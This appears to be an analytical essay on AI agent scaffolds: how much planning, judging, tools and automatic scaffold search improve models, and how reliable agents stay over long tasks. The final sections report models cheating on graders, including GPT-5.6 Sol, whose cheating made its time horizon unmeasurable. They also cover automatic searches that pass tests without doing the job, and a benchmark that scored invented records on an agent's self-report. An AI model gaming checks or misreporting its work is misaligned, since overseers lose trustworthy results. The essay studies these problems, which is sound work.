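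The software defect makes the size of the gap uncertain. When a run fetched web pages, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the published software couldn't read, and the run failed. This happened mostly in the two scaffolds with planning. In Opus's best scaffold, about 18% of its attempts at the harder questions didn't finish, nearly all because of the defect. The gap is 28 points if those attempts would have gone as well as the others, and 14 if they would all have failed anyway. The true gap is probably in between, because questions that need many web pages may be harder than average.

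The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two gave it a web search tool and a text editor. Those two did about equally well with Opus. Starace's statistical model, which combines both levels, estimates that they raised Opus's odds of a correct answer by factors of 3.3 and 3.6 compared with ReAct. Much of the large gap may therefore come from the tools rather than the planning or rating. Choosing tools is part of building a scaffold, so this still counts as a gain from scaffolding, but it is only weak evidence that elaborate loops help.

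Starace had also meant to let the models reason at length before answering, but he switched this off to control costs. The separate calls for planning and rating may have partly replaced that reasoning. If absorption is happening, the gap should be smaller with reasoning switched on, but we can't tell from this study whether it is.

Even with these problems, the study is evidence that the gain doesn't reliably shrink. For the three leading models, the gaps on harder questions were about 6 points, 17 points, and between 14 and 28 points. But the study isn't good evidence that the gain grows, because two of those three models had smaller gaps than Haiku, and the rating scaffold had no clear advantage over ReAct for Gemini or GPT-5.5.

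Scaffolds seem to add most when a model can do a task some of the time. A model that nearly always succeeds has little to gain, and a weak model may be unable to use the help. Haiku scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to write a full plan first, well below its scores in the other two scaffolds. If this pattern is general, each new model will make scaffolds less useful for old tasks and more useful for tasks previously out of reach. A fixed test would then show a plateau even if scaffolds kept helping with the hardest tasks models can do.

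A proper test of the plateau claim would run one model in the best scaffolds of successive years. Gundlach and colleagues say that the leaderboard has too little data over time to show how scaffolds have improved, or how much room for improvement is left. The nearest evidence comes from adding something new to a model that already has a good scaffold. Zhang and colleagues cite a case where automatic tuning of the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

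DeepSeek compared a single agent with a team in which a lead agent gives jobs to others, which work on the same files and message one another. On ProgramBench, a difficult programming test, the team met nearly all the requirements in 13.6% of runs after one hour, and the single agent did so in 12.8%. After eight hours, the figures were 30.0% for the team and 20.4% for the single agent. On a second test, FrontierSWE v2, the team scored 32.9% after 20 hours and the single agent scored 28.2%.

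DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the best team it found with its best single agent under the same deadline, but a team can do more computing in that time. DeepSeek also trained the team mode with rewards for delegating and communicating well, so part of the 10-point gain on ProgramBench came from training rather than the scaffold.

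## What was built between 2023 and 2026, and scaffolds designed by models

The record since 2023 is direct evidence on the lag claim, which is about how long scaffolds take to develop. When Egg Syntax wrote in June 2024, agents had been disappointing for little more than a year. The table also includes what came later.

| Date | What appeared | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | AutoGPT and BabyAGI | A model could go from step to step without a person prompting each one |
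| June 2023 | OpenAI's function calling | Models requested tools in a fixed format that software could read |
| April 2024 | SWE-agent | A model could search and edit a large code project through commands designed for it |
| November 2024 | Model Context Protocol | One connector could make a tool available to many scaffolds |
| February to May 2025 | Claude Code and Codex | Ordinary programmers could hand over whole repairs and features |
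| Late 2025 | Anthropic's first scaffold for long builds | An agent could carry on with a job after its context filled up |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's planner, builder and judge | Agents could build a working application from one sentence |
| March and April 2026 | Meta-Harness and AHE | Agents could redesign scaffolds themselves |

Before SWE-agent, developers mostly gave models the same commands that people use. A person can skim a long file, but a command that prints the whole file fills the model's context with text it doesn't need. SWE-agent, from researchers at Princeton, showed the model part of a file at a time and rejected edits that would cause syntax errors. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental evidence that a better interface could substantially raise a fixed model's score on SWE-bench.

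Anthropic's Model Context Protocol saved developers from writing a separate connector for every combination of scaffold and tool. Ten scaffolds and 100 tools would otherwise need 1,000 connectors, but with a shared protocol each scaffold and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. OpenAI and Google both backed the protocol in the spring of 2025.

AutoGPT came out at the end of March 2023, and Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. If Claude Code was the first widely used coding agent, it arrived 23 months after AutoGPT, or 26 months counting to its general release that May. A stricter test is when agents became good enough to rely on. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, says engineers noticed around Christmas 2025 that agents had started to work, which was 33 months after AutoGPT.

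The reader who told Egg Syntax that hard software takes years, not months or decades, was right about programming. But we can't tell how much of the delay came from the scaffolds, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had also come out shortly before that Christmas. McAteer finds it hard to say exactly why agents improved.

### Two years after the question

By June 2026, the basic design of a coding agent had settled. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (July 2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng describes much the same set of tools in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and agents like Cursor's. These agents can find, read and edit files, run commands, search the web, schedule background jobs and start other agents. For long jobs, they commonly keep plans, logs and results in ordinary files, and the model looks up what it needs.

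Anyone can now build a basic version of such a system. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that building a working long-running agent takes an evening, a short script and a file to hold the plan. The agent starts each round with an empty context and reads enough from disk to continue. Turning this into a dependable product takes more work.

Scaffold building was still new as an organised field in 2026. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, recalls that nobody at a software retreat early that year had heard of "harness engineering", a new name for building scaffolds. The next retreat, which he wrote about in July, had a whole session on it. Guo and colleagues list three other surveys devoted to scaffolds, all from April and May 2026. Because the field was so new, many easy improvements may still have been untried, though programmers had already worked on the basic loop for three years.

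Most of this record is about programming. General-purpose agents such as Manus were also built, but the table doesn't show when an agent could first run an accounts department.

### Anthropic's planner, builder and judge

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described how to build a scaffold that could work for hours on an application without human help. Simpler versions had failed.

First, models lost track of long jobs as their context filled up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to stop work early when it seemed to be near its context limit. Summarising the history didn't fix this, so an earlier scaffold periodically cleared the context completely and started a new agent with a written note on what had been done and what came next.

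Second, agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate judge is also a language model and tends to be lenient too, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make that judge sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

Rajasekaran first tried this on web design, where no program can check whether a page looks good. The judge opened each page in a browser and marked it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and the builder then revised the page. They repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds. The marks rose and then levelled off while there was still room for improvement, and Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one.

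The scaffold for whole applications had three agents.

- The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoided detailed technical instructions, because a mistake there would spread through everything built on it.
- The builder worked in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it agreed with the judge on what would count as finished.
- The judge clicked through the running program as a user would and marked the sprint against fixed thresholds. If any mark was too low, the sprint failed and the builder received a list of faults.

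The agents communicated by writing files for one another to read.

Rajasekaran asked the three-agent version for a program for making retro video games, and gave a single agent the same request for comparison. Both used Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked right, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version planned 16 features over ten sprints, and the agreement for one sprint had 27 criteria. Its games could be played, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

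The judge also took a lot of human work. At first it would identify a real fault, then dismiss it and approve the program. Rajasekaran had to go through several rounds of reading its logs, finding where its judgements were wrong and rewriting its instructions. This kind of labour could slow the development of scaffolds for work without ready-made tests.

The comparison covers only one request, and the person who built the scaffold also judged the results. The single agent had less than a twentieth of the scaffold's budget. With the same money, it could have made 20 attempts, and one of those might have worked.

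### What a better model made unnecessary

Rajasekaran then tried to make the scaffold cheaper. Cutting it drastically made the results worse and didn't show which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work.

| Part | What it was for | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the context | Sonnet 4.5 finished early near its limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
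| Sprints | Kept Opus 4.5 on track during long builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Judging every sprint | Caught faults before the next feature | Moved to the end of the build |
| Planner | Without it, the builder attempted too little | Kept |

With the smaller scaffold, Opus 4.6 built a music production program that runs in a browser, in about four hours and for $124 in model use. The builder worked coherently without sprints for more than two of those hours. The judge found serious gaps, such as clips that a user couldn't drag along the timeline and a record button that didn't record. Rajasekaran made a short song with the finished program, though the program was far from professional quality.

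Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and it had absorbed the function of a scaffold part that Rajasekaran had built for Opus 4.5, so the part was no longer needed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that a scaffold contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. Developers therefore have to keep retesting old parts, which takes time away from building new ones.

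The judge still helped on tasks at the limit of what the model could do reliably, but on easier tasks it only added cost. Rajasekaran expects that limit to keep rising, which would leave as much interesting scaffold work as before, but on harder tasks. This fits the comparisons that kept the model fixed, where scaffolds seemed to help most on tasks the model could do some of the time.

### A large job with an original to copy

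Agents have also done much larger jobs. Willison describes an emulator from 2026 that imitates many of Amazon's cloud services, so that programmers can test their code without paying for the real ones. A large group of agents wrote it and made 29,684 commits (saved sets of changes) in the first three weeks, or about one a minute, day and night. No person could keep up that pace, though the number of commits measures activity and not quality.

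But the agents were imitating services that Amazon already ran, so nobody had to decide what the services should do. Rajasekaran's music program had no original to imitate, so the planner had to invent the specification and the judge had to look for faults by hand. Most companies that want new software don't have a finished version to copy either.

### How a model searches for a better scaffold

If agents can write this much code, they might also write their own scaffolds. An agent tries to improve a scaffold much as an engineer would, starting with an existing one and a set of tasks that a program can grade. The agent changes the scaffold's code, and software reruns the tasks and saves the scores and logs. The agent then reads the logs to see why runs failed and proposes another change. The software keeps the versions that score best, and the model's weights stay the same.

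Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the aim as finding

H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)].

Here H is a scaffold, x is a task, τ is the record of the model's run on that task inside H, and r is the run's score. The formula picks the scaffold with the highest average score over all tasks of the relevant kind. A real search can only use a sample of tasks, so it may find a scaffold that does well on the sample but poorly on other tasks.

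How well early versions of this idea worked depended heavily on the model. Weng describes the Self-Taught Optimizer from 2023, a program that used a language model to improve programs, including itself. The program got better from round to round with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite its own scaffold, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. Human-designed scaffolds using the same model reached a range of scores, and 50% is near the top of it.

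Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. This weakens the lag claim, because an "ordinary engineering schedule" assumes that people do the engineering. If better models also build scaffolds faster, scaffold progress depends partly on model progress, and a forecast shouldn't assume that it has a fixed speed.

### Meta-Harness and ReCreate

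Meta-Harness uses Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to write new scaffolds, which other models then use. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. Testing one scaffold can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far too many for a context window, so Meta-Harness stores everything in files that Claude Code can search. In the most demanding case, Claude Code read a median of 82 files per round.

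The agent designed much better scaffolds when it could read the logs. On a set of text-sorting tasks, its best scaffold scored 56.7% when it could read the logs as well as earlier code and scores, and 41.3% when it could see only the code and scores. Adding summaries to the scores didn't help, and the best scaffold then scored 38.7%. Unlike a score, a log may show why a scaffold failed, for example that it gave the model the wrong examples three steps earlier.

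Lee and colleagues tested the scaffold their search found on examples the search had never used. It averaged 48.6% over three classification tasks, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed scaffold. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges from the facts of a case, where the score rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry task it scored slightly worse, at 14% compared with 16%.

They also searched for a scaffold that would find useful worked examples for hard maths problems. One scaffold from this search raised accuracy on 200 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used. This is some of the better evidence that a scaffold's gains carry over from one model to another.

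*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has an agent learn from logs, and is designed to keep it from tailoring its changes to single tasks. The agent suggests a change after each run, but before making any changes it compares the suggestions from a batch of tasks and keeps only what seems useful for the whole field. The final score comes from a different set of tasks than the one that guides the search.

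Some of the useful changes are very simple. In data analysis, the agent often tested a statistical model on the same data it had used to fit it, so the scaffold needed a rule to hold some data back. In software repair, the agent sometimes submitted an empty set of changes, and a check for this before submission raised the success rate by over 2%.

Hao and colleagues report that ReCreate did better than human-designed agents and earlier automatic methods across thirteen settings in four fields, even when it started from a minimal scaffold. It also cost less than earlier methods. They note that designing a single agent for Chollet's puzzles with one of those methods cost about $500, even with only 20 of the puzzles.

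### AHE on Terminal-Bench 2

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a system that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. The scaffold started with one tool, for running commands. GPT-5.4 did the tasks, analysed the logs and edited the scaffold. For each edit, it had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. The next round tested the prediction, and the software could undo edits that hadn't worked.

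Ten rounds took about 32 hours. The finished scaffold beat Codex, which scored 71.9% with the same model, though Codex did slightly better on the hardest tasks.

Lin and colleagues then added each part of the finished scaffold separately to the original. The memory, which held 12 short lessons from earlier runs, raised the score by 5.6 points. The tools added 3.3 points and the software that controls each run added 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. Several parts made the agent recheck its work at the end, so together they wasted steps on the same checks. This is a small example of how gains from scaffolding can level off.

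The model was much better at predicting improvements than damage. About a third of the tasks it predicted would improve did, five times the rate for random guesses. But it predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the rate for guessing. Without tests to catch the damage, a search like this may well make a scaffold worse with nobody noticing.

### Did the gains carry over?

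The AHE search used all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 77.0% was its best score on those same tasks. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes a scaffold look better than it is. If ten scaffolds are equally good and random error moves each score by about two points, the highest of the ten will be about three points too high on average.

Lin and colleagues therefore ran the finished scaffold, without further changes, on another benchmark and with other models.

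| Test and model | Original scaffold | AHE's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 (used in the search) | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The gains carried over to other models but hardly at all to other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the new scaffold completed only about two more of the 500 repair tasks, though it also used 12% fewer tokens. The results for the other models are less impressive than they look, because those models were tested on the same 89 tasks used to develop the scaffold, and a lesson about one of these tasks could help any model that attempts it.

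The three weaker models gained 5 to 10 points, while GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 when set to reason either less or more than it had during the search. Lin and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can work out for itself much of what the scaffold supplies, as absorption predicts. The time limits may also have suited one setting better than the others.

### Repeated attempts as a rival

A search for scaffolds runs the same tasks many times, so some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. They gave each method five attempts or rounds per task and averaged the results across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The agents could use the benchmark's tests to guide their work and recognise a correct answer in one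 condition, but had to judge their own work in the other.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| AHE: one scaffold improved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

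Simple repetition did best both with and without tests. Without tests, AHE lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, a single attempt in AHE's final scaffold solved 69.7% of tasks on average, only about two points more than in the original scaffold. Wang and colleagues also found limited improvement on tasks not used in the search.

This is a serious problem for claims that models can already design much better scaffolds, although the comparison puts AHE at a slight disadvantage. The original search had ten rounds with at least two runs per task, while this one had five rounds with one run per task. Wang and colleagues also switched off a part of AHE that looks up other people's scaffolds.

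The two approaches also cost money at different times. Suppose a company has 10,000 jobs. Five attempts at each would take 50,000 runs. A search that runs each of 89 tasks twice in each of ten rounds takes 1,780 runs, after which each job needs only one run. Even a small improvement could be worth paying for if it carried over to the 10,000 new jobs, but the evidence so far makes that doubtful.

Wang and colleagues found that redesigning the scaffold worked better than repeated attempts on one kind of task, long games with unfamiliar rules. In relative terms, scaffolds revised for each game scored 80% higher than repeated attempts on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest puzzles, and 11% higher on another set of games. Such games leave a lot of room for improvement and give the agent feedback throughout, not just a pass or fail at the end.

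Self-Harness, another system in Weng's review, looks more encouraging on Terminal-Bench 2. It raised GLM-5's score from 42.9% to 57.1% on tasks it hadn't used to find weaknesses. But it kept an edit only if the edit didn't lower the score on either set of tasks, so the tasks behind this result also influenced the final scaffold. A fully independent test would need a third set.

### What could slow automatic design

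Automatic search could speed up scaffold development a lot on tasks that a program can grade. AHE took about a day and a half to find changes that might have taken an engineer weeks of reading logs. But coding already has the best scaffolds, partly because code is easy to test.

Weng puts weak evaluation first among the open difficulties. Much valuable work has no quick and exact test. In research, for example, nobody can immediately judge the long-term value of a new idea. An agent can also succeed at the immediate task while causing problems later. It may fix a bug in a way that passes ordinary tests but makes the program harder for hundreds of other engineers to maintain.

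Better search can make a bad test more harmful, because when a scaffold is improved by passing tests, the search may find ways to pass them without doing the job. Weng therefore thinks the agent should not be able to edit the tests or its own permissions. She also worries that searches end up with many versions of the same solution, and that models learn too little from failed experiments because researchers rarely publish them.

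*SIA*, a 2026 paper by Hebbar and colleagues, reports that automatic edits mostly fix ordinary software problems, such as how a scaffold reads answers or retries a failed call, and rarely add expert reasoning that the model lacks. If so, that would favour the plateau claim, because a scaffold has a limited number of such faults. Their system can also change the model's weights, but Weng considers the evidence for it provisional because the baselines were weak and the system relied on much stronger models for guidance.

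Researchers have started to measure this ability directly. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark published in August, tests whether language models can improve scaffolds.

Weng expects scaffold design to become more general and automatic, and expects much of what scaffolds do to move into the models eventually. She still wants people to review the most important decisions, and says nobody yet knows how much of that review can be automated. Until someone finds out, human review will limit how quickly people can use automatic search in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

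## Whether agents stay reliable over many steps

How much review an agent's work needs depends on how often the agent goes wrong, and even rare mistakes add up over a long job. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken thought this accumulation of mistakes was why agents failed at long tasks. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of an agent that fails 5% of its steps on a task that needs 15 correct ones. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent completes the task with probability 0.95^15, or 46%. If it fails only 1% of its steps, the probability rises to 0.99^15, or 86%.

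This argument supports short timelines, because an agent that fails most of its long tasks may need only a modest improvement to complete most of them. But the same calculation can support the lag claim. An agent that fails 1% of steps completes only 37% of 100-step tasks, and each tenfold increase in task length requires a roughly tenfold cut in the error rate to keep the same chance of success.

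### Checking and retrying

A scaffold can change these figures by checking each step and retrying the ones that went wrong. Let q be the chance that a step goes wrong and c the share of errors that the check catches, and allow one retry. The step succeeds if it goes right the first time, which has probability 1 − q. It also succeeds if it goes wrong, the check catches the error and the retry works, which has probability q × c × (1 − q). Added together, these give a success rate per step of

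(1 − q)(1 + cq).

With a 5% error rate and a check that catches 80% of errors, this is 0.95 × 1.04, or 98.8%.

| Share of errors caught | Success per step | 15 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 67% | 7% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 83% | 30% |
| 100% | 99.75% | 96% | 78% |

In the 80% row, the check misses an error in 1% of steps, and in another 0.2% it catches the error but the retry fails too. More retries can only help with the 0.2%. Even unlimited retries would raise the success rate over 15 steps only from 83% to 85%, so the main limit is how many errors the check catches. In general, missed errors outnumber failed retries whenever c is below 1/(1 + q), which is about 95% here.

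A check can also reject good work. If it rejects a share f of correct steps, and the scaffold accepts whatever the retry produces, the success rate becomes (1 − q)(1 + (c − f)q). A check that rejects good and bad work equally often therefore adds cost without improving the success rate. Rajasekaran's judge at first had the opposite fault of approving bad work.

The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt. A model that has misunderstood the job may well make the same mistake again. If only half of the retries work, the 83% drops to 63%. But METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reviewed 63 runs, 31 of them by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and found that the newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating an action that had already failed.

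### Ord's half-life

METR's tasks don't divide neatly into steps, but each has a length in human time. The philosopher Toby Ord used this to turn the argument about steps into one about time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

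S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizon for any success rate. For 80%, solving 2^(−t/T) = 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322 T. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine in the success rate divides the horizon by ten.

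Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours (eight half-lives), but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at fixing their mistakes, or the most capable people in the group may have completed most of the long tasks.

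Later models fit the constant hazard less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The last column below is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
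| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

All six ratios are well below 0.322, but the individual figures are uncertain. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Its later estimate of the 50% horizon is almost the same, but its estimate of the 80% horizon has nearly doubled, and the range for that estimate still runs from 21 to 105 minutes. For Mythos Preview, METR claims only that the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, because just 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, which would make the ratio at most 0.19. All the models also did the same tasks, so a peculiarity of the tasks could lower every ratio at once.

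### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Two tasks can take a person equally long and still differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of 100 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and its chance of failure per minute is constant within each task.

On tasks that take humans 44 minutes, the agent completes about 99.5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, an average of 80%. On tasks that take humans 4.9 hours, it completes 97% of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones, an average of 50%. The ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon is therefore 0.15, very close to what METR measured for Opus 4.5, even though the hazard is constant on every task. A low ratio may just mean that human time is a rough guide to difficulty.

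Ord had warned about this in a 2025 footnote, but in February 2026 he changed his mind about the constant hazard. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task. The curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^a), where S(t) is the chance of reaching time t without failing and T is the 50% horizon. When a is 1, the risk is constant, and when a is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon (0.322^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.15).

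Hamilton's value of *a* for people was about 0.37, which would make their 80% horizon only about a twentieth of their 50% horizon. So a wide gap between an agent's two horizons doesn't show that it is unreliable in a way that people aren't. Ord points out that a lower value of *a* means more successes on very long tasks and fewer on very short ones.

The choice of curve matters a lot for work that needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while Hamilton's typical value implies 37 seconds. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve but considers all 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

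### Succeeding every time

An agent with a 60% success rate could have a 60% chance on every task, or it could always complete six tasks out of ten and never complete the other four. Tau-bench (Yao et al., 2024), which tests agents on customer-service requests, distinguishes these cases with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is a different measure, the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

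| | One attempt | All of four (pass^4) | At least one of four (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 13% | 97% |
| Always completes six in ten | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Retries and a good check would help the first agent a lot but would not help the second at all. An employer could still learn which tasks to give the second agent and then let it do them unsupervised.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task more than k times and calculate the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. METR normally runs each task six times. If five runs succeed, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is a third.

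Real agents fall between the two in the table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, its pass^4 on these tasks is about 35%. An agent with a 50% chance on each task would have a pass^4 of 6%.

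On the same assumption, two-thirds of GPT-5's failed runs were on tasks that it never completed. Douglas and Bricken's explanation doesn't fit those failures well, because an agent that fails through random slips should sometimes succeed. GPT-5 may instead lack a skill or make the same mistake each time, and repeating the run won't help in either case. If it keeps making the same mistake, a line in the scaffold may be enough to prevent it, like the rule that stopped agents from submitting an empty set of changes.

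The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If each attempt had depended only on the model, the length of the task and luck, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

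Repeated runs can also help show whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If the risk per minute is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, provided long and short tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones. The single two-hour success is more likely than the two one-hour successes if the risk falls during a task, and less likely if it rises.

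Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. METR's older data suggested a rising risk for all five leading models. The evidence was weaker in the newer data, which suggested a rising risk for three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

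A rising risk could mean that an agent's mistakes make later mistakes more likely, or that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao explains that METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because no task in it comes in several lengths. The test also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as an equal mix of easy and hard tasks.

Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. This length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, but Ord's original model, which assumes a constant hazard, implies that it would be four times shorter.

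### Reliability supplied by the scaffold

Some scaffolds make an agent reliable by doing the difficult part of the task themselves. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from September in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In their test, ComtradeBench, an agent has to collect every page of records from a simulated trade-data service. The service sometimes fails, returns duplicates or mixes in rows of totals. The standard scaffold repeats failed requests, removes duplicates and totals, continues to the last page and submits the result.

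Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100 in this scaffold, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also flawed because it relied on the format and the agent's own report of its work. A set of invented records received the same score as the correct set.

The researchers then left all these decisions to the model and compared its records with the true ones. Eight models now scored between 0.974, for Claude Fable 5, and 0, for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 is perfect. The zeros may exaggerate how badly the weakest models handled the faults, since each model also had to write out all the records again. GPT-4o came fifth on average but scored 0 in its worst case, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never scored below 0.787. An employer who has to correct the worst results would probably prefer Haiku.

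This supports the engineering view for routine work. If developers know in advance what will go wrong, ordinary software can handle it, and the model's reliability hardly matters. It also means that a high score may not show how a model would cope with a fault nobody planned for. The effect also appears in better-scored tests. Tau-bench marks the actual outcome, but the same researchers found that switching among its four scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267.

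Hardy and colleagues estimated how well rankings from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, built by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, would hold up on similar new tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the test. Rankings of the models alone, which also have to hold up in other scaffolds, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. A company choosing between finished agents can therefore rely on these results more than a forecaster judging how good the models are can.

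An agent can top a stable ranking and still behave inconsistently. Rabanser and colleagues (2026), including Kapoor and Narayanan, study consistency separately by repeating runs and rewording prompts.

### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's horizons depend on programs that score each result, and an agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. In the retry formula, this counts as an error that the check misses. Retries make such errors more likely, because a scaffold that keeps trying until the check passes will stop at the first successful cheat.

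Cheating was already affecting results on long tasks in early 2026. Metavert reports that METR reviewed passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. An agent that scores 60% on such tasks with an automated grader may therefore have an honest success rate of only about 50%.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating became too large a problem to correct for. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct, its simple scaffold. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. R&D World gives three estimates of the model's 50% horizon, which differ only in how METR treats the cheating.

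| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving the runs out discards data from some of the most informative tasks. That is why the range for the middle estimate is so wide.

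The lowest figure is probably the most useful for judging whether an agent can work alone, since a faked result is no use to an employer. It would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But the figure may understate what the model can do, because it might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. An increase in cheating could therefore look like slower progress in ability.

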